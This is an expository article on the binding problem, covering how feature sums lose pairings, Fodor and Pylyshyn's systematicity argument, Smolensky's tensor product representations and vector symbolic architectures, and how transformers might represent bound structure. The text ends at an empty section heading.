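# The binding problem and how transformers represent structured information

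## What binding is and where a transformer could do it

The binding problem is the question of how a system that represents several things at once also represents which of them belong together. Someone looking at a red square next to a blue circle sees two colours and two shapes, and also sees that the red goes with the square. A reader of "cats chase dogs" registers the three words and who does the chasing. The problem comes from research on perception and the brain, but it applies equally to artificial neural networks, which represent everything as vectors (lists of numbers). Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, routinely answer questions about who did what to whom, so some mechanism inside them tracks this information. Most of the candidate mechanisms are older than transformers.

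### Why a sum of features loses the pairing

A simple way to turn a scene into a vector is to give each feature its own vector and add up the vectors for the features present. With one unit each for red, blue, square and circle, the sums are as follows.

| | red | blue | square | circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **both together** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
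| blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **both together** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the feature vectors gives the same total for a red square and a blue circle as for a blue square and a red circle. Better vectors would not help, because (*r* + *s*) + (*b* + *c*) equals (*b* + *s*) + (*r* + *c*) for any vectors *r*, *b*, *s* and *c*. A more capable network further along would not help either, because it receives the same input in both cases and can only produce the same output. The ambiguity arises only when there is more than one object. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates it with a red apple and a green pear. The paper calls it the "superposition catastrophe", a name the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg gave it in the 1980s, and traces a simple form of it back to Frank Rosenblatt's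 1961 work on early neural networks.

Sentences have the same problem. If "cats" is (1, 0, 0), "chase" is (0, 1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 0, 1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both add up to (1, 1, 1). The sum is enough to work out what a document is about, but you can't tell from it who is chasing whom.

### Three problems under one name

Researchers have used the word "binding" for at least three things. One is the binding of features into objects, as with the square and the circle. Another is the binding of fillers to roles, where a role is a position in a structure and a filler is whatever occupies it. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of the one who loves. The third is the binding of values to variables, as when a line of a program sets *x* to 5, which is another form of the role-filler problem. van der Velde and de Kamps (2015), in *The necessity of connection structures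 in neural models of variable binding*, point out that people can do this even with a name they have never met. Told that someone's granddaughter Sonnet is brilliant, they can say at once who is brilliant.

The remaining problem, the unity of conscious experience, is why a person has one experience of a whole scene rather than many separate experiences of its parts. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, distinguish this "phenomenal" binding from "functional" binding, in which a system connects the right pieces of information and acts accordingly. They argue that a system can have functional binding without phenomenal binding. Experiments on transformers measure what information a network holds and how it uses that information, so they can provide evidence about functional binding, of both features and fillers, but not about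 whether experience is unified.

### When human binding fails

People seldom notice that binding takes any work. The best-known evidence that it can go wrong comes from *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Schmidt, 1982). An illusory conjunction is an error in which someone sees features that are in the scene but combines them wrongly, such as seeing a green rose in a red vase when the rose was red and the vase green. In one of their experiments, as described in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020), participants briefly saw four shapes of different colours with a black digit on either side. They had to report the digits first and then describe whichever shape a cue had marked. Guessing would have produced some features that were not in the display and some that belonged to the other shapes, but participants reported more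 features of the other shapes than guessing could explain. Treisman and Schmidt interpreted this as evidence that people must attend to one object at a time to join its features, and that the digits had kept participants from doing so.

The evidence for these errors has held up better than the explanation for them. Henderson and McClelland note that most later demonstrations used closely spaced items, and that in one of them people still made the errors when the display lasted fifteen seconds and they had no competing task. That looks more like crowding, the interference between neighbouring items in peripheral vision, than a shortage of attention. Whatever the cause, a person can get the features right and still pair them wrongly.

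Some vision scientists doubt that the binding problem exists. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that it is an artefact of theory: brain areas respond to several features at once, so the features don't need rejoining, and deep networks see well without a separate binding step. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, responds with displays that reliably make people bind colours to the wrong motion. In one, red and green dots drift in opposite directions, and the directions are swapped at the edge of the display. People fixating near the centre can see all the red dots moving the same way. Arnold's argument seems stronger. A population of neurons can respond to both colour and shape by simply adding the two responses, which leaves it ambiguous which colour belongs to which shape. Brain-imaging work by JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda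 Xu, summarised in Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik (2026), *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, found something close to this. Most regions of the visual pathway they examined carried both colour and form, but generally not particular combinations of the two.

### A unit for every combination

The most direct cure is a conjunctive code, which gives each combination its own unit. A "red square" unit and a "blue circle" unit come on for one scene, and a "blue square" unit and a "red circle" unit for the other. For sentences, a unit can stand for a word in a position. With three words and three positions there are nine units, in the order cats-1, cats-2, cats-3, chase-1 and so on:

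- "cats chase dogs" is (1,0,0, 0,1,0, 0,0,1)
- "dogs chase cats" is (0,0,1, 0,1,0, 1,0,0)

This removes the ambiguity but requires nine units instead of three. In general, the number of units is the number of words times the number of positions, so a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a text of 1,000 positions require 50 million units. The units for "cats" in first and third place also have nothing in common, so a network has to relearn for one whatever it has learned about the other.

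Giving each whole combination its own unit takes far more units. Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, imagine objects that vary along 32 dimensions (colour, size and so on) with 16 possible values each. One unit per possible object would require 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, units. Language has the same problem. van der Velde and de Kamps cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10²⁰ sentences of twenty words or fewer, so no brain can have a dedicated representation for most of the sentences it understands.

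This is an argument against using one unit per combination, but not against every code that mixes features. Cer and O'Reilly show that a mixed code can need far fewer units. With three colours and three shapes, there are 18 ways to show two objects that differ in both respects, and a plain feature code confuses them in nine pairs. Adding a single unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle separates all nine. One on/off unit would not be enough for three objects at once, because they allow six pairings. For their 32-dimensional objects, shown four at a time, Cer and O'Reilly calculate that 512 binary units could in principle distinguish every arrangement. This figure is a lower bound from counting bits, and they note that it leaves open whether a network with fixed weights could produce such a code. Other proposals avoid dedicated units by multiplying role vectors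 with filler vectors, or by having neurons fire in synchrony when their features belong to the same object.

### What a transformer starts with

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as a learned vector for that token, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Part of each layer works on each token's vector separately, and the other part, attention, moves information between tokens.

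*Transformers* (Millière, 2025) describes attention in two steps. The model computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's stream. It first compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, and turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. It then adds up the values in proportion to those weights, so the result for token *i* is the sum of *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ over all *j*, where *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* and *v*ⱼ is the value of token *j*. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. The model also receives information about position, for instance by rotating each token's query and key by an amount that depends on where the token is.

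Most language models use causal masking, which lets a token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Word order therefore limits which token can hold a bound pair. In "a red square", the stream at "square" can take up the colour, but the stream at "red" never receives anything about the shape. In "the square is red", the colour comes after the shape, so of the two words, "red" is the one whose stream can hold both.

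A transformer gives every token its own vector, so it does not begin with the ambiguous sum in the table. But attention produces a weighted sum, so the ambiguity can come back. Suppose that a head at the end of "a red square and a blue circle" spreads its weight evenly over the two colours and two shapes, and that their values reflect only the words themselves. Its output is a quarter of *r* + *s* + *b* + *c*, which would be the same if the colours were swapped. But if an earlier layer has already copied "red" into the residual stream at "square", a later head can put all its weight on "square" and retrieve red without blue. Greff and colleagues attributed the weakness of ordinary networks to the way information flows through them, which is largely determined by architecture and weights that are fixed at training time. Attention loosens this constraint because the attention weights *a*ᵢⱼ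 depend on the input text, even though training fixes how the model computes queries and keys.

### Finding out what a vector holds

Much research on the inside of language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. A vector is then roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. There can be more directions than dimensions if the directions overlap only a little. If every direction stands for a single feature, such as "red" or "square", then a red square and a blue circle add up to the same vector as a blue square and a red circle. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with binding only if some directions stand for more than a single feature, such as "red square" or "red, belonging to the first object".

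A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's internal vectors. Successful probes for "red" and for "square" are not evidence of binding, since both would work on a vector that only records which features are present. A test of binding has to probe for the combination, and the result can depend heavily on the type of probe. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, probed a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Their images held 18 coloured shapes out of 64 possible combinations, and they measured how much information about the combinations a probe could recover beyond what the list of features provides. From the single vector that summarises the whole image, a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, recovered 0.8 per cent of this information.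 A four-layer network recovered 42.4 per cent from the same vector. So when a linear probe finds no binding, the vector may still encode it in a form the probe can't read.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Later layers read the residual stream through their own fixed matrices, so information in directions that those matrices map to zero has no effect on the output, even if a separately trained classifier can easily detect it. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method.

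Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an internal vector. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a vector from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. Some papers call this an interchange intervention. One prompt might describe a red square and a blue circle, the other a blue square and a red circle, and both then ask for the colour of the square. Both prompts use the same words, so a vector from a token after the description reflects the same features in both runs and differs only in how they were paired. If copying it from the second run into the first changes the answer from red to blue, the vector carried the pairing and the model used it. A vector from the word "square" in the description is harder to interpret, because causal masking means that token has received only one of the two colours, so the patch moves the colour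 along with the pairing. A patch with no effect is also weak evidence, because the model may hold the same information at another token.

### Where the pairing could sit

One possibility is that the pairing sits inside a single vector. The residual stream at one token would then hold several items and record which ones belong together, using directions for combinations, products of roles and fillers, or a separate set of directions for each entity. Replacing that vector should be enough to swap the answer, and errors should become more common as the vector holds more pairs.

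A transformer could also spread binding information across tokens. Each token's stream might hold one item, perhaps with a marker shared by the items that belong with it, and attention would combine them only when the model needs them. Capacity is less of a problem here because a longer text has more vectors, but the model has to find the right token. The vision transformer of Huang and colleagues fits this picture better than the first. A probe that could select among all the patch vectors recovered 94.1 per cent of the pairing information, more than twice as much as was recovered from the summary vector.

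Finally, training can store a pairing in the weights, such as France and its capital, Paris, so the model can produce it even when it isn't in the prompt. But a prompt does not change the weights. If a prompt introduces a blue banana and a purple lemon, and the model later gives the right colour for each, the weights may hold the procedure for matching colours to fruits, but the pairings must be somewhere in the activations.

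## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument and what it demands of a network

A conjunctive code, which has a separate unit for each word in each position, can distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", but it does not explain why everyone who understands one of these sentences also understands the other. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this gap central to their attack on connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. They argued that thoughts consist of symbols that have other symbols as parts, and that a network can account for such thinking only by implementing a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits do.

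### The premises

The argument starts from two properties of thought. One is productivity. People can understand sentences they have never met, and no sentence seems to be the longest possible. A speaker can keep extending "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", for example. A finite brain can't store an endless list of thoughts, so it must build them from a limited stock of parts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland rejected the premise of productivity, pointing out that people get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed such failures to limited memory, since other nested sentences are easy. They added that a computer can get more memory without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network itself. This point is weaker against transformers, which add a vector for each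 new token and apply the same weights to all of them, at least up to some maximum length.

Fodor and Pylyshyn rested their argument mainly on the other property, systematicity, because they did not want to depend on a premise that their opponents denied. Whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A tourist with a phrase book can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker is in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it likely that most animals' minds are systematic too. It would be odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the reverse. Reasoning is also systematic. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence about him and one other person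 going, and from one about him and three others, can also infer it from one about him and two others.

The next premise is that symbols with constituents explain these facts. If the thought that John loves Mary is made of symbols for John, loving and Mary, then the thought that Mary loves John has the same parts in a different arrangement. Anyone who has the parts and can combine them can then have both thoughts. Each part must also mean roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Idioms like "kick the bucket" are exceptions because their words do not have their usual meanings. Finally, mental processes must respond to the structure of the symbols. For example, a rule that turns any symbol of the form "P and Q" into P works however complex P is.

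*Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* (Aizawa, 2020) contrasts this with a mind that has an unstructured symbol for each thought, say ♥ for "John loves Mary" and ♣ for "Mary loves John". Such a mind could lose ♥ and keep ♣. A mind that builds both thoughts from the same parts can't lose only one of them by losing a part. Without "loves", for instance, it can form neither.

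The remaining premise is that connectionist networks lack constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The label "A&B" contains "A", but the node has no such part, and the network would run the same way under any other labels. Spreading each node over many units would not change this, because a pattern across a thousand units can still be a single symbol with no meaningful parts.

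They also considered a code that builds the role into each feature, so that the thought that John loves Mary becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This set differs from the one for Mary loves John, but the code can still fail to distinguish thoughts with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" produce the same set, because nothing in it records whether Mary is loved or hated. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the two, but their number would approach the number of sentences in the language. Also, in the network, the feature "John-agent" is no more closely related to "John-patient" than to "has a handle", so the code can't explain why a mind with one of the two John features should also have the other.

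Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can have structured symbols, because a network can imitate any computer and then has whatever symbols that computer has. But they regarded such a network as an account of how the brain carries out symbolic processing, rather than as an alternative to it.

### Explaining systematicity and merely having it

A network that behaves systematically does not refute the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that one can build a network that can represent that John loves Mary only if it can also represent that Mary loves John, but one can equally build a network that can represent only the first. So even if minds are networks, that does not explain why every mind we find is systematic. A connectionist could stipulate that all brains contain the systematic kind of network, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted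 to know what mechanism ensures this.

So a language model that answers questions about both sentences correctly has met only part of the demand. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and note that many tests of neural networks measure only the behaviour. A model may pass such a test by using a shortcut, or fail it despite having well-structured representations because a later part of the model can't use them. Researchers still dispute whether transformers meet the 1988 challenge, and benchmark results can't settle the question without evidence about what happens inside the models.

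### Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that networks can have constituents, but of a looser kind. Subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee. Doing the same for a can of coffee leaves a somewhat different pattern. On this view, "coffee" is a family of similar patterns that vary with the context.

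Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that similarity is not enough for reasoning. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" stands for a slightly different relation in each premise, it is hard to see why the conclusion follows. Requiring only that both relations be transitive would not help. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but nothing follows from turtles being slower than rabbits and rabbits being furrier than Ferraris.

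This objection works against a code in which everything about a constituent changes with its context. But a vector can vary and still keep a component that is the same in every use. If later steps read only that component, they will treat "slower than" the same way in both premises. Experiments can test whether a network has such a component.

Smolensky later proposed an exact scheme, the tensor product, which multiplies role vectors by filler vectors so that the network can recover each filler without storing it as a separate part. Fodor and his colleague Brian McLaughlin replied that constituents that are not actually present can't cause anything. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, disputed an earlier step in the argument. They argued that connectionists had already made many attempts to put structured representations into networks, so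 the presence of structure could not divide the two sides.

The philosopher David Chalmers objected that the argument would rule out systematicity in every neural network, including those that implement a symbol system, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on connectionism. Since the brain is a neural network, the argument would also imply that human thought is not systematic. The objection is fair against the 1988 paper's broadest statements, such as the claim that the mind's architecture is not a connectionist network. It is weaker against the narrower claim that calling something a network does not explain its systematicity.

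### Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either

Kenneth Aizawa accepted that connectionism fails to explain systematicity, but argued that the symbolic theory fails too. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his example of a machine that builds sentences from the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the same sentences with the names reversed. The machine can therefore represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John, even though its sentences have real constituents and each constituent keeps its meaning. To rule out such machines, defenders of the symbolic theory have to add an assumption about which rules a mind contains.

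Phillips (2007), reviewing Aizawa's book in *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*, explains that by Aizawa's standard, a theory doesn't explain a fact if it needs an extra assumption whose only purpose is to produce that fact. Aizawa takes this standard from the history of astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could accommodate this only by adding an assumption that tied the motion of these planets to the Sun's. For Copernicus, it followed from their orbits lying inside the Earth's. Network and grammar theories both need an extra assumption of this kind to produce systematicity. The philosopher Robert Hadley agreed that both need additional assumptions, but concluded that both explain systematicity once they have the right ones. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity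 of Inference*, replied that the assumptions are arbitrary in both cases.

This standard may be easier for trained networks to meet than it looks. Researchers can study how a language model is trained, so an assumption about its training need not be arbitrary. For example, if names occur in both roles throughout the training text, a single code for each name may be easier to learn than a separate code for each role, and experimenters can check this by changing the text. The 1988 argument still shows the need to identify the mechanism that makes the ability to represent one arrangement go together with the ability to represent the other. This need applies to symbol systems as much as to networks.

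### Variables, individuals and the problem of two

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the demand more specific in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He argued that a mind needs operations over variables, meaning rules that apply to whatever fills a role, including fillers the learner has never seen in that role. His simplest example is copying. Someone who sees 1010 paired with 1010, 0100 with 0100 and 1110 with 1110 will expect 1111 to go with 1111. Marcus showed that a standard network with one unit for each digit tends to output 1110 instead. Such a network learns each output digit separately and does not acquire the general rule that the output is the same as the input. Because every training example ended in 0, the last output unit learned only to produce 0.

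Marcus also drew on his own experiments with seven-month-old infants. The infants heard about two minutes of artificial sentences with a pattern such as "ga ti ga", and then sentences made of new syllables. They listened longer to the ones that broke the pattern. Because the syllables were new, the infants must have learned something about which positions held the same syllable. A transformer is better placed than Marcus's network to learn such rules because it applies the same weights at every position. Practice with a digit in one place can therefore help with the same digit elsewhere, though this does not ensure that the transformer learns a general rule.

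He also demanded that a mind distinguish individuals from kinds. Someone who owns two identical mugs and chips one of them knows that the other is still intact. A network that represents each mug only by its features has the same pattern for both, so it can't record which one is chipped. More detailed features don't solve the problem, because the mugs could be alike in every feature the network detects. The network needs a way to represent each mug separately from its features.

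The linguist Ray Jackendoff raised a closely related difficulty, the "problem of two", in *Foundations of Language* (2002). His example is a sentence about a little star beside a big star. If a network represents "star" by activating a unit or a pattern, activating it a second time changes nothing, and the network represents one star that is both little and big. Several copies of the pattern would allow several stars at once, but then the network would need copies of every word it might use twice, and some way to treat the copies as the same word. The "John-agent" features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised amount to such copies, one for each role.

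### Three positions on networks and symbols

Eliminativism is one of three main views of how networks relate to symbols. In this debate, it means that networks replace symbols, so a theory of thinking can do without them. A well-known example is Rumelhart and McClelland's model of the English past tense, which learned which past-tense forms go with which verb sounds and had no explicit rule for adding "-ed". Some philosophers use the same name for the more radical view that psychology can do without representations, but connectionists generally accepted representations.

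Implementationalism is the view that the mind is a symbol system and that networks explain how the brain runs it. For example, the computer scientist David Touretzky wrote a program called BoltzCONS that built the lists and stacks of an ordinary programming language out of network units. Marcus was sympathetic to implementationalism.

Limitivism, the position associated with Smolensky, holds that symbolic rules describe a network approximately and become accurate only under idealised conditions, just as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics for large objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote Smolensky's claim that intuitive thinking can generally be described precisely only below the level of ordinary concepts.

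The three positions lead to different expectations about the inside of a transformer. If implementationalism is right, researchers should find codes for fillers that they can move from one role to another with little loss, and rules that work equally well for every filler. If limitivism is right, they should find reusable codes that are only roughly the same in different contexts, with errors that depend on which items occur together. If eliminativism is right, they should find no reusable code for a filler such as "John", even in a transformer that gets its answers right. These are differences of degree, so a single model could be closer to one position for names and to another for verbs.

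### Four tests for a transformer

The arguments above lead to four tests of a network's internal vectors. One checks whether the network reuses the same code for a filler in different roles. Researchers could train a probe to detect John in vectors where he is the agent, then try it on vectors where he is the patient, the one acted upon. The result means little if the vectors come from the word "John" itself, because every occurrence of a token starts from the same learned vector. It means more if they come from a later token whose vector contains information from the whole sentence. Even if the agent and patient codes differ, the network is still reusing a common code if a single transformation turns every name's agent code into its patient code. It isn't if each name needs its own transformation.

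Another test is whether editing one constituent changes the model's behaviour accordingly. If researchers change the agent in the model's representation of "John loves Mary" to Bill, the model should answer "Bill" when asked who loves Mary, and still answer "Mary" when asked who is loved. The edit has to change only the part of the representation that encodes the agent, since replacing an entire vector may change both people. This test follows from Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that a symbol's structure cause what the system does, which a probe alone can't establish.

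The code should also extend to pairs of roles and fillers that were absent from training. Vegner and colleagues use three levels that Hadley defined. At the weakest, a system can handle new sentences as long as every word appeared in the same position during training. The intermediate level extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. At the strongest, a system can handle words in positions where they never occurred in training, such as "Mary loves John" when "Mary" was never a subject. It is hard to know what a large language model's training text left out, so researchers can use invented names, or train a small model and hold back some of the pairs. They can also check whether an edit developed on some pairs works on others.

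Finally, a network should keep two instances of the same kind distinct. If a text describes a little star and a big star, researchers should be able to change the model's representation of the little star's colour without changing that of the big one. Each occurrence of the word "star" has its own vector, so this is mainly difficult when one vector has to represent both stars. Features alone can't distinguish two stars with identical features, so the model needs something else, such as the order in which the text mentions them.

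A conjunctive code would let researchers edit one constituent at a time and would keep the two stars distinct. But its representations of John as agent and John as patient would have nothing in common, and it would have no trained unit for a new pair. The tests that can distinguish such a code from the structured symbols Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind are therefore whether the network reuses a constituent's representation across roles and whether it can represent new pairs.

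## Binding by multiplication with tensor products

The tensor product representation (TPR) combines reusable parts into one vector from which we can still recover which part goes where. Smolensky (1990) developed it in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. A TPR describes a structure as a set of roles and their fillers, each represented by a vector. It multiplies each filler vector by its role vector, which preserves the pairing, and then adds up the products.

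### Multiplying fillers by roles

In "Ann helps Bob", Ann has the role of agent and Bob has the role of patient. The verb could have a role too, but two pairs are enough to show how the scheme works. Binding a filler vector *f* to a role vector *r* means forming their outer product, *f* *r*ᵀ, a matrix with a row for each number in *f* and a column for each number in *r*. Each cell holds the product of its row's number and its column's number. The sum of these matrices over all the pairs, *T* = Σ *f*ᵢ*r*ᵢᵀ, represents the whole structure.

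Let Ann be (1, 0) and Bob (0, 1), and let the agent role be (1, 0) and the patient role (0, 1). The two sentences then have different matrices:

| | "Ann helps Bob": agent | "Ann helps Bob": patient | "Bob helps Ann": agent | "Bob helps Ann": patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first is the identity matrix and the second has its columns swapped.

Recovering a filler is called unbinding. It requires a vector *u*ⱼ for each role such that *r*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ is 1 if *i* = *j* and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the matrix *T* by *u*ⱼ gives *T* *u*ⱼ = Σ *f*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) = *f*ⱼ, because every other term is zero. In the example, the role vectors are perpendicular and have length one, so each can be its own unbinding vector. Multiplying by (1, 0) gives the first column, which is Ann in one sentence and Bob in the other. The same method finds a role from its filler,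 although for "Ann helps Ann" it would return the sum of both roles.

With vectors as simple as these, the TPR is a conjunctive code, with one unit for Ann as agent, another for Ann as patient and so on. Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier network codes for structured data are also special cases of the TPR. Some gave each role its own bank of units and represented the filler by a pattern in that bank. In the general case, the role and filler vectors are both arbitrary patterns, and every unit can help represent every pair.

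The general scheme also gives a rule for computing a pair's pattern from its two parts. For the 50,000 words and 1,000 positions considered earlier, a TPR needs 51,000 vectors, from which the patterns for all the pairs can be computed. Once a network has a vector for a new name, the rule determines how to represent that name in every role.

A network can also transform a TPR without unpacking it. Multiplying *T* on the right by a matrix that exchanges the two role vectors turns "Ann helps Bob" into "Bob helps Ann", and the same matrix works for any two names. Smolensky proves that several standard operations on lists and trees can also each be done with a single linear map, including removing the first item of a list and moving the others up one place. These operations come close to the processes Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, which respond to the structure of a representation whatever its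 parts are.

The choice of roles affects which structures can be stored together without confusion. Smolensky considers storing the strings *ab* and *cd* in the same matrix, using "first" and "second" as roles. The result is the same as for *ad* and *cb*, because *a* and *c* are both bound to "first" and *b* and *d* to "second". Fodor and Pylyshyn had found the same problem with features such as "John-agent" when a thought has two clauses. One remedy is to use roles like "has *b* on its right", which tie *a* directly to *b*. These roles have parts themselves, so representing them systematically requires more tensor products.

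### Crosstalk

Role vectors are not always perpendicular. Suppose the agent role is still (1, 0) but the patient role is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. "Ann helps Bob" now has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by the agent vector gives (1, 0.6), which is Ann plus 0.6 of Bob. This unwanted contribution from other pairs is called crosstalk. Smolensky proves that, for role vectors of equal length, the share of each wrong filler equals the cosine of the angle between its role and the one being unbound.

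In this case the crosstalk is avoidable. The vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role, so multiplying *T* by it returns exactly (1, 0). Such vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. But they get longer as the roles become more alike, and a longer unbinding vector amplifies any noise in *T*. The vector's length is 1.25 here, but it would be about 7 if the dot product between the roles were 0.99.

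A role space with *d* dimensions can have at most *d* linearly independent roles. Using more roles than that makes some crosstalk unavoidable, but it can be small. Smolensky shows that the average overlap between two random role vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. By his formula, the combined intrusion from the wrong fillers becomes as large as the correct filler at about 13 role-filler pairs for 100 dimensions and about 126 pairs for 10,000. He calls this estimate very conservative because it adds up the sizes of all the intrusions, even though positive and negative ones partly cancel. If they cancel as random numbers do, the net error for *n* pairs is about √(*n*/*d*), which reaches the size of the correct filler only at around *d* pairs. A TPR therefore degrades gradually as pairs are added, whereas a memory with a fixed number of registers cannot store another item once they are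 full.

### When adding is enough

Binding does not always require multiplication. A network could mark Ann as the agent by adding the agent vector to hers. If Ann + agent is stored in one vector and Bob + patient in another, later steps can tell who has which role. The original transformer did something similar by adding a position vector to each token's vector. Some proposals about how language models tag entities also rely on addition.

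If a network adds each name to its role and then adds the two pairs together, it can't tell who did what to whom, because (Ann + agent) + (Bob + patient) equals (Ann + patient) + (Bob + agent) for any choice of vectors. With outer products, the representations of the two sentences differ by (Ann − Bob)(agent − patient)ᵀ, which is zero only if the two names share a vector or the two roles do.

A network can get products from sums by applying a nonlinear function to each filler-role sum before adding the pairs together. Squaring each entry of *f* + *r* gives *f*² + 2*fr* + *r*². When these results are added over the pairs, the squared terms are the same for both sentences, but the middle term depends on the pairing because it multiplies filler by role. The part of a transformer layer that works on each token separately is nonlinear, so it could compute something similar. A transformer can therefore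 bind by addition if each token's residual stream holds one pair, but it needs multiplicative binding if it sums several pairs into a single stream.

### Keeping the vector small

The outer product of a filler vector with *m* entries and a role vector with *n* entries has *mn* entries. Outer products of 64-dimensional fillers and 64-dimensional roles would take up an entire residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a common width for mid-sized language models. There could be 64 perpendicular roles, but the filler vectors for 50,000 words would have to share 64 dimensions.

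Nesting makes this much worse because each further level multiplies the size again. In "Eve knows that Ann helps Bob", Ann is the agent of the thing known, so her vector has to be multiplied by two role vectors. In *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026) calculate that trees of depth five with 128-dimensional vectors require about 3 × 10¹⁰ numbers.

Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) avoid this growth by compressing each product back to the size of its parts. In holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate introduced in the early 1990s, the binding operation is circular convolution. For vectors with three entries, numbered from 0, the bound vector *c* is:

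- *c*₀ = *f*₀*r*₀ + *f*₁*r*₂ + *f*₂*r*₁
- *c*₁ = *f*₀*r*₁ + *f*₁*r*₀ + *f*₂*r*₂
- *c*₂ = *f*₀*r*₂ + *f*₁*r*₁ + *f*₂*r*₀

The nine products on the right are the nine cells of the outer product, summed in groups of three. Other VSAs multiply the two vectors entry by entry, which keeps only the cells on the diagonal. If every entry of the role is 1 or −1, multiplying by the role a second time undoes the binding, because each entry times itself is 1. The bound vector is as long as each of the two vectors that formed it, so a network can bind it to another role and nest structures to any depth without enlarging the vector.

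When a VSA's vector holds several pairs, unbinding returns the right filler plus noise from all the other pairs. A VSA therefore usually needs a clean-up memory, a list of all valid fillers from which it picks the one most similar to the noisy result. Pence and colleagues put the noise from *N* items stored in *d* dimensions at around √(*N*/*d*) times the signal. With 1,000 items in 128 dimensions, the noise is almost three times as strong as the signal. But 20 random pairs in 4,096 dimensions would produce noise only about 0.07 times as strong. The right word would then have a similarity score of about 1, and the highest-scoring of 50,000 wrong words about 0.3. A vector of that width can hold the facts of a short passage, though a real residual stream also has to carry other information.

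When there are more vectors than dimensions, choosing the vectors carefully does little to reduce their overlap. Pence and colleagues cite the Welch bound, which sets a minimum for the average squared overlap in this case. For 1,000 vectors in 128 dimensions, it implies a typical overlap of at least 0.083, while random vectors have about 0.088. Their scheme represents each filler by several vectors and multiplies them into a tensor whose size does not depend on the depth of the structure. This reduces interference, but the memory can then only check whether a proposed filler is present, so finding what fills a role requires trying every candidate.

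### One family of codes

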